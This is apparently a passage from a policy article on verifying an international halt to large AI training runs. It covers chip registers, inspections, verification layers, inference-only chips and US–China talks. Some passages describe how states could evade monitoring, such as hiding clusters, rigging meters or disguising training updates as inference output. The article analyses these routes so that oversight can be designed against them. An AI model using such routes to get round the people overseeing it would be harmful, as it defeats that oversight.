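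Each country would have 120 days to gather its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction, so that a country couldn't hide chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped.

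Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status complicates any treaty with China. According to the draft, Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, though it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

### How officials would check a halt under the treaty

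Suppose an informant leads US officials to a forbidden run in a Chinese data centre. Once China learned of the run, it would have to stop the training and report it to the technical body, which would have to approve any restart. The US officials would not need to prove which model the chips were training, because nearly every run of that size would be illegal.

If the site was already on the register, inspectors would have physical access and could check what the chips did next. They could also compare the chips with the register to make sure nobody had moved any to continue the run elsewhere.

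An undeclared site would require a challenge inspection, a visit that one country demands because it suspects a violation. Under the draft, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China must approve these inspections by consensus, which might let either country block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would still be informative, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests presuming that a country that won't cooperate has broken the rules. The other members could then use diplomacy, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. Countries might still need coercion under the treaty, but they would be enforcing a rule they had agreed on.

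Inspectors would have little time to react to a violation at a large site. The month-long example run would pass 10^24 FLOP after about seven hours, and a job using all of Colossus 2 would pass it in about half an hour. The treaty therefore depends on inspectors knowing what the largest clusters are doing before a run starts and being able to stop a forbidden run soon after it passes that point.

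The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. It cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, one H100 could do what takes more than 16 today, and registering clusters would no longer be enough. At the tenfold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, this would take a little over a year. A research ban is much harder to check than a list of buildings, although the draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

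### Evidence that neither side can forge

A government that suspects a domestic company of falsifying records can search its offices and prosecute its managers, but it cannot do this in a rival state. The host state controls the building and the staff, and perhaps also the company that made the meters, so it could fake much of what an ordinary inspector sees.

The visiting state has reasons to cheat too. It might invent a violation to justify sanctions, or supply a meter that secretly copies the model. The evidence therefore has to convince each side even if that side assumes the other is lying.

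The United States may suspect that a power meter built by China gives false readings, and China may suspect that one built by the United States is used for spying. The two countries could order 50 identical meters, take apart 20 chosen at random, and install the rest under seals from both. If five of the 50 were rigged, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time, though experts would still have to recognise that it was rigged.

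Anthropic has warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). The company also says the incentive to cheat is enormous, because whoever keeps training while others pause could take the lead. A state that cannot check whether its rival has paused may therefore refuse to pause, even if it would prefer that both did.

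### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. They believe each could be enough by itself if fully developed, but they recommend using several because a method may have a flaw that only the cheating state knows about.

| Layer | How it works | Is it ready? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
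| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common | Rivals cannot yet confirm that a finished chip matches its published design; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | No | Engineers need suitable taps, small clusters that both sides trust, and a way to recognise undeclared work |
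| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate a site's total computing, and trusted machines repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the two agree | No | Operators may disguise their code and data; the sensors need tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Yes | Success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Yes | Some people lie well |
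| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agents, intercepted messages and other sources | Yes | Other countries may not accept the findings |

Combining layers makes a violation less likely to go undetected. If each layer missed half of all violations and the misses were independent, three layers together would miss one in eight and all six would miss one in 64. But the misses may well not be independent, because the layers that are ready now all depend heavily on people. A state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of informants at once, which is a good reason to develop the technical layers soon. Baker and colleagues call for funding, pilot programmes and attempts by outsiders to defeat each method.

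Scher and Thiergart similarly found in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. They argued that inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Choussat and Khoja developed this into a proposal they call whole-lab inspection. US and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes.

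Like the evaluators that Amodei proposed, these inspectors could identify the halted run but could not find a secret project. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects using chipmakers' records, satellite images and electricity use. Those methods could still miss a cluster of 40,000 chips, so the scheme would protect a halt of an enormous run much better than a halt of a smaller one.

### The hardwired pause

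In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the plan, summarise it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which answer users' questions efficiently but lack operations that training requires. One version of the plan would build an approved model's parameters into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them while developers replace their best models so often.

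The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Inspectors could watch a small number of factories instead of every data centre.

Once inference-only chips had replaced the old ones, officials would rarely need to locate an individual run. They could leave a data centre alone if its machines couldn't train models, no matter who rented them. This would remove much of the difficulty with shared sites and secret tenants.

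Inference-only chips may leave a gap for reinforcement learning. If they could run any model, they might generate the model's attempts at tasks while a hidden cluster of older chips adjusted its parameters. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could restrict these chips to approved models, which would close the gap if the restriction held.

The new chips do nothing about a run already under way on old ones. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, about 96% would still be working after ten years. Governments would have to collect or destroy the old chips, and monitor them in the meantime.

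Countries would also have to find the chips. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain the pause without a complete enough census of existing chips. Fithian told Nautilus that businesses leave long paper trails for such expensive equipment, partly because they claim tax deductions for it. Those records would help to find honest owners, but smugglers and secretive governments would leave fewer of them.

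A long pause makes a small gap in the census more dangerous. If the census missed 1% of the world's computing power, the uncounted 200,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about two years. Fithian argues that cheating on the scale needed would be very hard to hide, and estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. His argument is persuasive if all those chips are in one place, but weaker if the cheater spreads them out and has years to spare. The hardwired pause therefore reduces the long-term need to watch individual runs, but makes a complete register of existing chips more important at the start.

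Officials would also need to check that registered old chips were only doing inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three measures and considers at least one of them necessary for confidence that such checks would slow training substantially:

- Operators prove what more than 95% of their computation was for, or make an equivalent proof about memory.
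- The machines erase their memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden run.
- Inspectors repeat enough of the work to ensure that less than 0.01% of the machines' output capacity could carry hidden data, such as training updates disguised as answers to customers.

According to the post, no known prototype meets any of these standards. Even the first standard would leave room for smaller runs, since five per cent of Colossus 2 could complete the 10^26 FLOP example in about 39 days.

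### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. They are also setting up a direct channel so that either can quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident.

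The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Trump later admitted that they had not discussed what these would be, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian article citing Reuters. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

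At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement covers how one country would verify what the other was training, and Bessent's account of the dialogue does not mention inspections or chip registers.

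The incident channel could still help halt a run. If US officials learned of a dangerous run in China, they would have someone to call, and China could use its own police and knowledge of the site. But a warning would not oblige China to act, and US officials would have no agreed way to confirm that the run had stopped. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The dispute over US chip restrictions continues, and the US tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting.

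### Secrecy, espionage and unequal burdens

Companies fear that foreign inspectors would learn their training methods or steal a model. Under the Scher draft, inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and staff would supervise and log their access to sensitive files. Baker and colleagues hope that trusted machines can eventually check the work and report only whether it followed the rules.

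Choussat and Khoja reply more bluntly that determined states can steal these secrets anyway, by hacking companies or bribing and coercing their employees. This may be true of many secrets, but it would do little to reassure a company whose government has ordered it to open its files to a rival. Spies need time to steal secrets and risk being caught, whereas inspectors would see much of the same material as part of their job.

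Military planners also worry that a register of clusters gives a rival a list of targets. The Scher draft lists as an advantage that chips gathered in a few places are easier to "surveil and disable if necessary", but argues that nuclear powers have accepted similar risks. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A data centre that also does military work would probably need separate buildings for it, so that inspectors could see the civilian chips without entering the military buildings.

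A common limit on training would also burden countries unequally. The United States has far more chips, so its companies would have to give up more planned work, and the Scher draft admits that its proposal would give up the US technological lead. China might object that a freeze preserves the American companies' better models and larger market. Holliday's coauthors concede in Mint that a pause could turn today's leading developers into privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

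Countries without large AI companies would have little say. Xi warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Scher draft would give the United States and China, but not smaller countries, a veto over the technical body's decisions, and it would deny AI chips to countries that don't join. Members could keep using existing models and would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted work. Countries on the executive council would pay the coalition's regular budget, which would ease the financial burden on smaller countries.

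Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that any treaty would work. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article says American protection of allies has done more than the treaty to limit their spread. The Scher draft replies that there would probably be more nuclear states without the treaty, but acknowledges that a single violation could be catastrophic if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades. The objection is weaker against an agreement to halt one enormous run, because only a few countries have enough chips to resume it and even a delay could give governments time to respond.
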